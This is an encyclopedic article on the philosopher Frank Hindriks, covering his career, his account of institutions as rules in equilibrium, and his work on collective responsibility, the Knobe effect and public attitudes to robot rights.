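# Frank Hindriks: career and work on institutions, collective agents and autonomous machines

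## Education, posts and the route to work on machines

Frank Hindriks (born 1974) is a Dutch philosopher with a background in economics. He is professor of Ethics, Social and Political Philosophy at the University of Groningen. He works on what institutions and organised groups are, and on when groups and their members deserve blame. Since about 2020, he has also worked on machines that act without human oversight.

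His main field is social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what social things such as money, firms and states are and what makes them exist. A chemist could describe a banknote's paper and ink completely without learning why a shopkeeper accepts it, and the same slip would buy nothing where nobody treated it as money. A university's buildings have an address, but the university could sell them all and carry on elsewhere. Hindriks raised this puzzle in the title of a 2012 article, "But Where Is the University?". Much of the field deals with institutions, the lasting social arrangements such as property, marriage or money that govern how people behave towards one another. It also deals with collective agents, organised groups such as companies, universities or states that can decide and act in their own right.

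If a company can act, people may also be right to blame it, which connects social ontology to ethics. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking moral responsibility. An agent has a forward-looking responsibility when it has an obligation to do something, as a lifeguard has to watch the water. Once the time for acting has passed, the responsibility is backward-looking, and the lifeguard may deserve praise or blame, depending on whether they kept watch.

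On their account, blame has three conditions. The one blamed must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them; must have performed the act or caused its result; and must have known, or ought to have known, that it was wrong. A justification, an excuse or an exemption can remove blame. Someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move because their mother needs urgent care has a justification, and someone who was coerced has an excuse. Small children are exempt because they have not yet acquired enough of the ability that moral agency requires. Hardly anyone questions whether ordinary adults are moral agents, but for companies and machines this is the condition in dispute.

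### From economics to social ontology

Hindriks's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an associate degree in the humanities from Dordt College in Iowa (1993) and master's degrees in economics (1999), philosophy (2000) and the philosophy of economics (2000) from Erasmus University Rotterdam. During those years he was a student assistant at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, then a researcher at EIM, a firm that studied small businesses, and in 2000 a guest in the institutional analysis department of the CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy analysis bureau. From 1997 to 1999 he also assisted Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics at Rotterdam who later supervised his doctorate.

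Hindriks spent a year at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, where he earned an MLitt (a research-oriented master's degree) in 2001, and then returned to Rotterdam. The Dutch research council, NWO, funded his doctoral project, "The Economic Institutions of Society". He defended the dissertation, *Rules and Institutions: Essays on Meaning, Speech Acts and Social Ontology*, on 9 June 2005, and the university awarded it a distinction. The subtitle's two subjects, speech acts and social ontology, are linked in the work of John Searle, the American philosopher who did much to found modern social ontology. Searle came to institutions from the theory of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising. Hindriks's earliest articles, from 2002 and 2003, are about Searle.

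Research visits put Hindriks in touch with others who had theories of acting together. Philip Pettit and Seumas Miller sponsored a stay at the Australian National University in 2003, Raimo Tuomela one in Helsinki in 2004, and Michael Bratman one at Stanford in 2007. Pettit matters most for what follows, because Hindriks has argued ever since with his view that organisations are themselves fit to bear blame.

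### Posts and offices at Groningen

Hindriks moved to Groningen as a postdoctoral researcher in August 2005 and has stayed. He became assistant professor in 2008, associate professor in March 2013, adjunct professor (*adjunct hoogleraar*) in January 2014 and full professor in May 2018. His dissertation was on rules and speech acts, but by 2014 his focus had shifted. The University of Groningen's announcement of that year's appointment, *Frank Hindriks appointed Professor of Ethics, Social and Political Philosophy* (2014), described his research as mainly about the moral responsibility of individuals and the social responsibility of organisations. His inaugural lecture in October 2015, "Shared Responsibility in a Divided Society", was also about responsibility.

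Part of the shift goes back to a Veni grant, NWO's award for early-career researchers. Hindriks dates the grant from July 2008 to June 2011 and gives its number, amount (€208,000) and title, "Normativity in Action. A New Theory of Moral Responsibility". The SCOOP profile *Prof. dr. F. A. (Frank) Hindriks* dates it to 2005. SCOOP is a Dutch research programme on sustainable cooperation to which Hindriks belongs. The later date is more credible because Hindriks gives it with the details of the award, and because the SCOOP profile is out of date elsewhere. It still lists him as director of Groningen's Centre for Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE), a post he held from January 2018 to August 2021.

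Hindriks is now a fellow of the PPE centre and head of the department of Ethics, Social and Political Philosophy, according to his University of Groningen staff page, *prof. dr. F.A. (Frank) Hindriks*, last revised in February 2026. This is his second term as head; the first ran from 2013 to 2017.

Outside Groningen, Hindriks was a founding member of the European Network of Social Ontology in 2007 and of the International Social Ontology Society in August 2012. He served as the society's vice-president until 2018. He was also a founding editor of the *Journal of Social Ontology* and co-edited it until 2021. The Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities elected him a member in March 2020. His CV calls this society the "Royal Dutch Academy of Sciences and Humanities", which could be confused with the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate body.

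Oxford University Press published the book that draws this work together, *The Structure of the Open Society: Social Ontology Meets Collective Ethics*, in 2025. Colleagues had already met in Groningen in March 2018 to discuss a manuscript called "The Structure of Society".

### The collaborators

Hindriks's co-author on institutions is Francesco Guala, a philosopher who wrote a book on the methodology of experimental economics. Hindriks was a critic at a session on that book in San Francisco in 2007 and reviewed it in print the following year. In 2015 the two published a theory that treats institutions as rules people have reason to follow, and they later wrote together on what institutions are for.

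Hindriks recently co-wrote an article on collective agents with Niels de Haan, who had earlier commented on the 2024 paper about machines and organisations. "In Praise of Collective Agents" appeared online in March 2026, according to the University of Groningen's research portal.

Hindriks works with psychologists and sociologists mostly through the SCOOP programme. He has taken part since it began and later replaced the philosopher Martin van Hees on its board. Much of the cooperation consists of jointly supervising doctoral students. Hindriks supervised a project on degrees of responsibility with van Hees and the sociologist Rafael Wittek, and one on group norms and sustainable energy use with the psychologists Russell Spears and Linda Steg. Hindriks, Wittek and the philosopher Lisa Herzog also wrote a 2025 article on how institutions decay from within. When SCOOP asked for the key ingredient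 of sustainable cooperation, Hindriks answered that people's motivation to comply with social norms depends largely on whether they see those norms as legitimate and fair.

Herman Veluwenkamp, Hindriks's co-author on machines, started out differently. According to *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic*, a university profile (Vos, 2025), he spent years as a software developer for large telecommunications companies, where ethical worries came up only at the coffee machine. He left to study philosophy at Groningen, took his doctorate in 2020 and became an assistant professor there in about 2023.

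### How machines entered the work

Neither the CV nor the university's pages give Hindriks's own reasons for taking up machines, so the route described here is inferred from the dates of grants, committees and papers.

Hindriks first worked on technology in projects about energy. In 2015 NWO's programme for responsible innovation funded a project on redesigning the electricity market, which he ran with the economist Machiel Mulder. A larger project on socially responsible heating systems followed in 2017, with Steg and Pauline Herder, a systems engineer at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). These projects concerned fairness and public acceptance, not machines that make decisions.

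From September 2015 to August 2018, Hindriks held a small network grant, €30,000 for six workshops, called "Responsibility in Society and Technology". It linked Groningen to TU Delft, which has a strong group in the ethics of technology, and to the universities of Helsinki and Tampere in Finland. Despite the grant's title, the three events that Hindriks lists for the network were about groups: a conference on collective intentionality (the capacity of people to share aims and plans) in The Hague in 2016, a workshop on collective responsibility in Helsinki in 2017, and the 2018 meeting on his own book manuscript. He had already given talks at Delft in 2009 and 2010, but the grant gave him regular contact with people who were asking about technology the questions that he was asking about organisations.

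In 2013 Hindriks examined the Finnish philosopher Pekka Mäkelä's Helsinki thesis on collective responsibility. In 2019 Mäkelä and Raul Hakli published an article on the moral responsibility of robots in the same issue of *The Monist* as Hindriks's "The Duty to Join Forces". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks later cited Mäkelä and Hakli's article among the works that compare machines with organisations.

Hindriks's first publication on machines was a survey of public attitudes to robot rights. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" with rights and obligations, and politicians, robotics researchers and lawyers objected in an open letter. Nobody had reliable data on what the public thought, so de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) surveyed 200 people in the United States for *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*.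 Maartje de Graaf works on computing at Utrecht University, and Koen Hindriks is a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Frank Hindriks worked on the conceptual questions about rights and reasons.

The questionnaire listed 20 rights adapted from human rights treaties, a draft declaration on animal rights, corporate law and writing on robots. The right to food became a right to access energy, the right to health became a right to updates and maintenance, and the right not to be killed became a right not to be "terminated indefinitely". Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they opposed or favoured each right. They also rated how convincing each of 21 possible reasons for giving robots rights would be if it were true, such as that robots can feel pain, use language or love people. Other questions covered what robots look like and what they will one day be able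 to do.

The journal version, *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks 2022), added respondents from Europe and Asia, bringing the sample to 439: 200 from the United States, 97 from the EU and 142 from Asia. The answers about rights fell into two groups. About 80% of respondents agreed that robots should receive updates, have access to energy, process the data they collect and not suffer abuse. Respondents were less willing to grant social and political rights, such as voting, owning property or earning fair wages. The reasons also fell into two groups, one covering cognitive abilities such as language, attention and learning, and the other covering pain, feelings and conscience.

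The researchers sorted respondents into three groups by their answers. One group of 99 people, who tended to be American, expected future robots to have both thoughts and feelings. The largest group, of 245, tended to be Asian and expected robots to have thoughts but doubted they would have feelings. The most sceptical group, of 93, tended to be European and older, and saw robots as machines that could do little more than interact with their surroundings. In the largest group, only the belief that robots would one day have feelings significantly predicted willingness to grant them social and political rights, and it accounted for 19% of the variation in that willingness.

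The respondents do not represent the public of three continents, because they were paid online workers and those in Europe and Asia had to pass an English test. The regional samples also differed in age and education, and the researchers call a cultural explanation premature. Some respondents may have read "access to energy" as a technical requirement rather than a right, and may have objected to the abuse of robots because it damages somebody's property. The best-supported finding is that people who expect more of future robots tend to be more willing to give them rights, but this is a correlation, and a general liking for robots could explain both attitudes.

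Two details of the survey matter more for Hindriks's later work than the percentages. One of the 21 reasons was that humans can no longer be held responsible for what robots do. This is the idea of a responsibility gap, a supposed case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did but no human can be blamed. The article also compares robots with organisations, which are not really persons but have legal rights that serve human interests.

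In December 2020, between the survey's first fieldwork that April and its publication the following March, Hindriks sat on the committee that examined Veluwenkamp's doctoral thesis, "Objectivity Without Reality". The thesis belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and whether anything makes them true, so his role on the committee shows only that the two men knew each other's work. The turn to machines came while Veluwenkamp was in the ethics and philosophy of technology group at TU Delft, where he wrote his first paper with Hindriks. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) argues that responsibility gaps, which had been an item on the survey's questionnaire, do not exist and that the real danger is a shortfall of control. By the time of their 2024 paper, both were in the department that Hindriks heads, and comparing machines with organisations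 had become their method. They apply assumptions about companies to machines, and assumptions about machines to companies, to see which still hold.

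## Institutions as rules that people have reason to follow

Social scientists and philosophers disagree about what an institution is. Some take it to be a set of rules, others a pattern of behaviour that sustains itself. Hindriks first argued that the two views could be combined in the 2005 dissertation, and later developed the idea with Guala in two papers that appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2015. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala 2014) was addressed to economists who study institutions, and *A Unified Social Ontology* (Guala and Hindriks 2014) to philosophers.

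### Rules and equilibria

Douglass North, who shared the 1993 Nobel prize for economics, called institutions the "rules of the game" of a society. This view is useful for policy, since governments can write and change rules, and it helps explain economic growth. For example, property rights encourage people to invest, and bankruptcy rules reduce the uncertainty when a business fails.

Searle distinguished regulative rules from constitutive rules. A regulative rule, such as "Drive on the right", governs something people could do without the rule. A constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C" and makes a new kind of action possible. In football, for example, putting the ball in the net counts as scoring a goal. Without the rules of football, people could still kick balls into nets, but they wouldn't be scoring goals. Searle took institutions to be systems of constitutive rules,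 which give objects and people a status, such as being money or being president, and attach rights and duties to that status.

The rules view has trouble explaining why people follow some rules and ignore others. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers. It had still not been repealed in 2010, when politicians proposed doing so, although nobody had tried to apply it for a long time. On many American highways the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and traffic moves at up to 75. Hindriks and Guala use incentives to explain why the effective limit differs from the official one: the police see little point in fining someone who drives at 67, while drivers have good reason not to go above 75.

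The rival view starts from incentives. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing what they do if the others don't change. The American philosopher David Lewis used this idea in 1969 to explain conventions. Drivers hardly care which side of the road they use, but once everyone else keeps right, each has a strong reason to do the same. The pattern can last even if nobody designed it or wrote it down.

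But many equilibria are not institutions. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When a second male enters an occupied patch, the two fight briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. Biologists model this as an equilibrium, yet few people would say that butterflies have property. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but the players can reach it without thinking about each other at all.

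Hindriks and Guala set three conditions for an institution. It must solve a coordination problem that has more than one equilibrium, people must base their actions on a shared signal, and they must be able to represent the resulting pattern as a rule. Butterflies fail the last condition because they respond to which of them arrived first and cannot switch to another signal, whereas people keep inventing new ones. Hindriks and Guala define an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium. They acknowledge that the economists Masahiko Aoki, Avner Greif and Christopher Kingston had already combined rules with equilibria, and they add Searle's constitutive rules.

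### The grazing game

*A Unified Social Ontology* illustrates the theory with an invented story about two real African peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka. The Nuer graze cattle north of a river and the Dinka south of it. When the river dries up, either group can cross, and every piece of land is open to dispute. The payoffs for any one piece of land are as follows, with the Nuer's first.

| | Dinka graze | Dinka do not graze |
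|---|---|---|
| **Nuer graze** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Nuer do not graze** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both graze, they fight and get nothing. If neither does, they avoid a fight but waste the grass. The two outcomes in which one side grazes and the other gives way are equilibria, but they are unequal, and the game doesn't determine which side should give way.

If each side privately tosses a coin to decide whether to graze, the four outcomes are equally likely, and each side averages (0 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1, the same as it would get by never grazing. If someone instead tosses a single coin in public and announces whose turn it is, exactly one side grazes each time. Each side then gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5.

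The dry riverbed can replace the public coin. The Nuer graze if the disputed land lies north of the riverbed and hold back if it lies south, and the Dinka do the reverse. If the land is equally likely to lie on either side, each group again averages 1.5. Nobody gains by breaking the pattern. A Nuer herder who grazed everywhere would get 2 in the north and 0 in the south, an average of only 1. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players tie their choices to the same outside event.

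An outside observer would see a regularity, with Nuer cattle grazing north of the river and Dinka cattle south of it. A Nuer herder would see a rule to graze on the north side and keep off the south. Guala and Hindriks conclude that the two traditions had described the same thing, one from outside and the other from inside. The mathematics does not explain why the herders use the river as their signal, since "graze on Mondays" could also work. The river stands out because each group had always kept to its own side, and Guala and Hindriks leave it to history and psychology to explain such facts.

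### Rewriting constitutive rules

So far the Nuer and the Dinka have only regulative rules, which in Searle's view are not enough for an institution. Guala and Hindriks reply that a constitutive rule is a regulative rule with a name inserted in the middle. They use "property" in a deliberately thin sense, covering grazing and nothing else, and the rewriting goes like this:

1. Start with the regulative rule: if land lies north of the river, only the Nuer graze it.
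2. Introduce the term "Nuer property" and say when it applies: if land lies north of the river, it is Nuer property. This is the base rule.
3. Say what follows from having that status: if land is Nuer property, only the Nuer graze it. This is the status rule.
4. Join the two: if land lies north of the river, it is Nuer property, and if it is Nuer property, only the Nuer graze it. This is the constitutive rule.

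Searle's formula gives only the base rule. Someone who learns that northern land counts as Nuer property, but not what anyone may do with it, has learned very little. Removing the term "property" leads back to the first step, and the herders behave the same way throughout. Guala and Hindriks conclude that the term adds nothing to the institution itself.

Real owners can plough, rent out or sell their land, and the word "property" saves effort by summing up a long list of such rules. English has no special noun for driving on the left because one rule covers it. Separating base rules from status rules also shows how an institution can vary from place to place. In medieval Finland squirrel pelts were money, and elsewhere shells or coins were. The base rules differ, but the status rule, that money is a medium of exchange, stays the same.

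The rewriting is convincing for grazing but less complete for more extensive rights. To cover sale, Guala and Hindriks add that the Nuer can transfer land that is their property, which puts the word "property" back into the rule that was supposed to explain it. To remove the word, they would have to specify who may use the land after a transfer and who may transfer it next, which looks possible, but they do not do it.

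### The 2015 symposium

The *Journal of Institutional Economics* published six commentaries on the paper for economists. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejected the reduction outright. In Hindriks and Guala's paper, the signal was who had occupied the land first, and the strategies were instructions to use the land if you were first and otherwise to keep off it. They summed these up as a rule that gives the first occupier a *right* to exclusive use. Searle asked where the right had come from, since the instructions contain none. Owners don't have to use their land, and they still own it if they leave it idle.

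This is a fair criticism of the summary. It applies less to *A Unified Social Ontology*, which does the rewriting without any rights and adds permissions and prohibitions afterwards, for example that the Nuer may graze north of the river and the Dinka may not. Guala and Hindriks represent the force of a prohibition as a reduction in the payoff from breaking it, which could come from a fine, other people's resentment or a bad conscience. A large enough reduction can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If a norm against exploiting cooperators takes 3 off the exploiter's payoff, defecting against a cooperator yields 0, and cooperating becomes the best response to cooperation.

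Searle's deeper objection was about promises. Drivers keep right because others do, but people who make a promise are bound by it even if most people break theirs. Obligations give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, and Searle denied that any equilibrium could produce such reasons. In *Understanding institutions*, their reply to all six commentators, Hindriks and Guala (2015) answered that a theory of institutions should be compatible with different theories of normativity, which explain why people ought to follow rules. They said it needs to specify the social and psychological mechanisms that allow people to override selfish desires. This reply explains how promising can survive as a practice but leaves open Searle's question of why a promise binds the person who made it.

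The economist Robert Sugden objected from the other side in *On 'common-sense ontology'*. He saw no reason why the categories of social science should match everyday ideas, any more than those of chemistry should. His work on conventions had drawn on studies of animal conflict, and he thought that a theory covering both butterflies and people was better for being more general. Hindriks and Guala replied that they were not committed in advance to saving the common-sense notion of an institution or to treating humans as exceptional, and that simple rules of precedence shade into sophisticated institutions such as marriage. That concession weakens their case for the third condition, which rested partly on the intuition that animals have no institutions. They can still point to the human ability to invent new equilibria, but Sugden suspected that any animal capable of learning from rewards could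 arrive at new ones too, and gave birdsong as a possible example.

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that the theory gave equilibria too little weight. In *Institutions, rules and equilibria* (2014), he argued that Lewis's theory is the fundamental one and that the standard notion of equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium, suits it best. Guala and Hindriks had already reduced this disagreement by pointing out that a correlated equilibrium of the grazing game is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the river. In their reply to the symposium, they added that coordination does not require common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The remaining dispute with Binmore is mostly about which game to treat as basic.

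In *On defining institutions* (2015), the institutional economist Geoffrey Hodgson distinguished explaining institutions from defining them, two tasks that the theory combines. He accepted that equilibria help to explain institutions, but he thought behavioural outcomes were a poor basis for defining them and preferred a definition in terms of rules.

### What institutions are for

In *Institutions and Functions*, Guala and Hindriks went on to identify types of institution, such as marriage, by the coordination problems they solve. They treat each country's version of an institution as one solution to those problems. On this view, reform has a limit, because an institution changed so much that it no longer solves those problems has become something else.

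Hindriks and Guala (2019) distinguish two senses of "function" in *The functions of institutions*. In the causal sense, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it persists. The heart's function is to circulate blood, and the function of institutions is to produce the benefits of cooperation. Money, for instance, lets a meat producer get vegetables from a grower who does not want meat, which barter would not allow. In the second sense, an institution's function is the value it serves. A traffic light at a crossroads prevents collisions, but it is also fair, since no driver always has to give way.

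The distinction lets Hindriks and Guala explain why bad institutions last. Gender norms may help couples to earn more and raise children while leaving women with the worse share. Once such roles exist, women can have an interest in conforming even if they resent them, a point Hindriks and Guala take from the philosopher Ann Cudd. People can therefore have reason to follow a rule that ought to be abolished. Seumas Miller, by contrast, ties an institution's function to an end that its participants share. Hindriks and Guala object that couples who marry only for the tax benefits are still married. They admit that they have no general account of how institutions arise.

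### Decay and the open society

In *How institutions decay*, Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek (2025) argue that institutions can weaken from within, through psychological and cultural changes that leave the formal structure untouched. If institutions are equilibria, by contrast, they should be stable until something outside disturbs them. The paper draws on goal-framing theory, which distinguishes the motives of feeling good now, gaining money or status, and doing the right thing. Only one motive dominates at a time, and the wish to do the right thing is the easiest to displace. It needs constant support, above all from seeing other people act on it. A nurse who sees colleagues cutting corners may start to treat the work as just a way to earn a living, and others may then do the same.

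On this account an institution is strong when its members have more motivation to comply than they need. The surplus can shrink for years before anyone behaves differently. This fits the earlier theory. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff deduction for exploiting a cooperator could fall from 3 to just over 1 and everyone would still cooperate, but once it dropped below 1, cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. Herzog and her co-authors support their account with case studies, which illustrate the mechanisms but do not measure how often decay begins inside an organisation. They expect organisations devoted to ideals such as justice to be especially fragile, because these organisations depend most on the weakest motive.

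In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended societies whose members are free to criticise and reform their institutions. He counted holism, the view that a society is more than the individuals in it, among the ideas that threaten such societies. Hindriks defends a holist view in his 2025 book, *The Structure of the Open Society*, and denies that it threatens them. The theory of rules in equilibrium does not settle that dispute, because it explains institutions through individuals' choices and leaves open whether groups have attitudes of their own. The case for holism depends more on collective agents, and on whether a company or a state can itself be responsible for what it does.

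## Whether organisations can be blamed and praised

When a company causes harm, people often blame the company as well as its staff. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) describes the two main positions. Individualists think that only human beings can bear responsibility. They accept that there is no blame to assign beyond what individuals deserve, even if that seems too little for the harm. Collectivists think that some groups bear responsibility of their own, even when no member is at fault.

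In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote that talk of a group's beliefs is an indirect way of talking about its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that most industrial workers are. Christian List grants that this may be right for a social class, which has no procedure for making decisions. Companies, courts and universities do have such procedures, and Peter French argued from 1979 onwards that these procedures make a company an agent. David Copp, Philip Pettit and List have since defended similar views. Hindriks agrees with them that some organisations can bear blame, but stresses that being an agent is not enough to make an organisation open to blame.

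### Agents and moral agents

List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to reach those goals based on what it represents. Even a thermostat arguably meets this definition. But only a moral agent can deserve blame. Many animals pursue goals but cannot judge right and wrong, so nobody holds them responsible.

A minimal agent has goals and something like beliefs, and it can act on its own. Unlike a moral agent, it cannot respond to moral reasons. In "Collective Agency: Moral and Amoral" (2018), Hindriks applied this distinction to organisations, arguing that a group is a moral agent only if its structure lets it respond to moral reasons. For example, an investment fund whose rules allow the board to discuss only expected returns would be an agent but not a moral agent. Even if every director had a conscience, none of them could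 put a moral objection on the agenda.

If an organisation rewrites its procedures so that moral objections no longer reach the people who decide, it seems to exempt itself from blame for whatever it does next. List and Pettit had also noticed this possibility, but thought that few groups would adopt such rules and that the law should forbid them. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, replied that an organisation might profit from getting rid of its moral competence, and that laws differ from place to place. De Haan traces the blame back to the decision to rewrite the procedures. Since an organisation can always restore its procedures, it can also answer later for what it did in the meantime.

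Hindriks's "The Social Construction of Collective Moral Agency" (2024) connects moral agency with the theory of institutions. Four kinds of rules, some procedural and some social, make an organisation into an agent that can reflect on its conduct, commitments and values. People make these rules and can change them, so whether an organisation is a moral agent depends partly on internal politics.

### Deciding what no member supports

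Quinton's view implies that a group's decisions reflect what its members think. A voting example shows how a decision can fail to do so. Three directors must decide whether to fit a safety device. They agree that the company should fit it if, and only if, the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it.

| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Affordable? | Fit the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
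| **Director A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

If the directors vote on each premise and then draw the conclusion, the company fits a device that all three think it should not fit. If they vote only on the conclusion, the company rejects the device even though each premise in its favour has majority support. With three directors, this conflict between a unanimous conclusion and the votes on the premises requires at least three premises. A premise passes only if at most one director rejects it, so two premises could give at most two directors a reason to oppose the device.

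List and Pettit argue that, to stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold views that its members do not. This gives some support to the holism of Hindriks's 2025 book, but it does not make the group independent of its members, since their votes and procedure together determine its views. The example also leaves the question of blame open, because the directors knew how the procedure worked and an individualist can hold each of them answerable for using it.

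### When every member has an excuse

Copp tried to show that groups can be blameworthy without first assuming that they are moral agents. Hindriks and De Haan (2026), in *In Praise of Collective Agents*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. An organised group has done something morally bad.
2. Every member has an excuse or a justification, so none of them is to blame.
3. There is therefore a shortfall of blame.
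4. The group is therefore to blame.
5. The group is therefore a moral agent.

Pettit reverses the last two steps. He first argues that organisations can understand moral choices and control what they do, and then assigns them the missing blame. His main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but no court held any individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Pettit compares such a shortfall in responsibility to a deficit in financial accounts.

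Hindriks objects that perhaps nobody is to blame. Suppose an unprecedented pandemic fills a hospital with patients while many of its doctors and nurses are ill, and some patients go without treatment. The sick staff have an excuse, and so do the healthy ones, because there are too few of them. The hospital has one too, since nobody could reasonably expect it to have prepared for such an event. The members' innocence therefore does not show that the group is guilty, however unwelcome it may be that nobody is responsible. List, though a collectivist, makes a similar point about a freak stampede in a town centre.

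Hindriks prefers to start with the organisation, first establishing that it is a moral agent and has no excuse of its own. Its responsibility then passes down to its members, except where they have excuses. Hindriks calls these exceptions "distribution failures". In the ferry case, the employees made small mistakes, which the company's sloppy culture may excuse, but the company cannot use its own culture as an excuse.

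This version avoids the faulty step, but it assumes from the start that the company is a moral agent, so it loses the appeal of Copp's argument and will not persuade an individualist. The ferry case is also disputable, since managers who tolerated the sloppiness may have had no good excuse. In a 2025 paper on the moral failures of collective agents, Hindriks returned to organisations that go wrong in this way.

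### People who are not yet a group

Some harms involve no organisation. Suppose a cyclist is trapped under a car that four passing strangers could lift only together. None of them has a duty to lift it, because none can do so alone, and the four are not an agent that could have a duty as a group. In *The Duty to Join Forces*, Hindriks (2019) argues that in many such situations each person still has a duty to approach the others, persuade them to help and then act with them.

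If all four walk on, each has neglected something they could have done, and people can blame them individually. In *A Reducible or Irreducible Collective Responsibility*, a review of Hindriks's article, Boccacci (2021) points out that List and Pettit's defence of group responsibility does not cover random collections of people, because such collections are generally thought not to be agents. The duty Hindriks describes covers some of these cases without treating strangers as a company.

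The duty is harder to apply when millions of people are involved and one person's effort makes little difference. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks sets two conditions for an obligation to contribute in such cases. The person must have a good enough prospect of helping to bring about the outcome, and must be able to raise its probability by an appropriate amount. The passers-by easily meet both conditions, but a single consumer may not.

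### Praise for a company whose staff want their pay

Most of this debate has been about blame, but Hindriks and De Haan argue that a group can also deserve praise when no member does. They start from a difference between praise and blame that Hindriks defended in 2008. Praise requires the right motive, so someone who does good out of indifference does not deserve it, whereas a person can be blameworthy for doing harm out of indifference.

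They then argue that a company's motives can differ from those of its staff. In standard economic theory, a firm pursues profit while its employees work for their wages, which is why firms need managers and incentives. An investment firm may take over a rival because its policy is to seek profit, even if everyone who works on the takeover only wants to be paid. Hindriks and De Haan see no reason why a firm could not also have a moral aim that its staff do not share.

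Their example is a chocolate company that stops buying cocoa from a supplier that exploits farmers. Its policies require decision-makers to give weight to justice and sustainability, whatever they personally care about. One officer must look for exploitation, and another can halt production. Staff who find evidence against a supplier must report it, and a confirmed report ends the contract. The employees follow these rules for money or status, but the company acts because the supplier exploits people, so the company deserves praise and the employees do not. A second company that drops the same supplier because the beans cost too much deserves no praise.

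One objection is that a whole cannot be morally better than its parts. Hindriks and De Haan reply that a company's concern is not the sum of its members' concern, because it also depends on policies and roles. They accept that some members must be able to respond to moral reasons, and that if the staff become hostile to the fair-trade policy, the company's commitment may become too fragile to deserve praise.

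The example includes little detail about who wrote the policy and why. If the founders cared about farmers, they may deserve the praise, even if they have since left. If they wanted a good reputation, it is less clear that the company's own reason is fairness. Hindriks and De Haan need only one possible case in which the company deserves praise and its current members do not, and they have probably described one. But the praise may still be traceable to people who have left. The journal published a corrigendum to the article on 8 May 2026.

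### An experiment on blame, praise and intention

Hindriks has also studied how people judge individuals. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had done so intentionally, but when it helped, 77% said the help was not intentional. Hindriks explains these answers by the chairman's indifference to something he should have cared about. On his account, ignoring a reason against the plan makes the harm intentional, but ignoring a reason for it does not make the benefit intentional.

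Hindriks, Douven and Singmann (2016), in *A New Angle on the Knobe Effect*, repeated the experiment with about 150 people for each version of the story. They asked whether the chairman had intentionally brought about "the effect on the environment", which avoided the words "harm" and "help". Participants also rated the chairman on a seven-point scale from very blameworthy to very praiseworthy. In the harm version, those who blamed him more were more likely to say that he had acted intentionally. In the help version, few people said so, and participants' ratings of him made no significant difference to their answers. The result counts against the theory that people infer intention from how much blame or praise they think someone deserves.

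Later studies cast doubt on it. Zyglewicz and Maćkiewicz (2018), in *Objective and epistemic gradability*, tested 1,074 Polish speakers and 306 English speakers. In both experiments the ratings also predicted judgements of intention in the help version, although among the Polish speakers the link was weaker than in the harm version. They calculated that a study with 150 people per version would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a link of the size they found among English speakers.

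In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and a six-point scale. Knobe's original finding held up strongly, with 90% seeing intention in the harm version and 8% in the help version. People who saw intention gave 1.6 points more blame for the harm and 1.6 points more praise for the benefit than those who did not. The difference in praise was clear even though only 86 people saw intention in the help version. The 2016 study was probably too small to detect a real link between intention and praise.

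None of these surveys can show whether the chairman deserves blame, let alone the company. But they show that ordinary judgements are looser than the principle behind the chocolate example. The Germans who denied that the chairman had helped intentionally still gave him an average of 2.3 for praise, where 1 meant none. In the later *Moral Bookkeeping*, Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers acknowledge evidence that people do not always require intent for praise, and suggest that people judge the parts of a case separately, then add up the verdicts. By that looser standard, the chocolate company's employees might deserve some praise too, and the contrast with their employer would shrink.

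### What an organisation can deserve

An individualist can accept that groups act, and even that they make decisions no member wants, but still deny that groups deserve blame. *The collective fallacy* (2013) makes the first part of this case by arguing that moral agents acting together as a group does not imply that the group is a moral agent.

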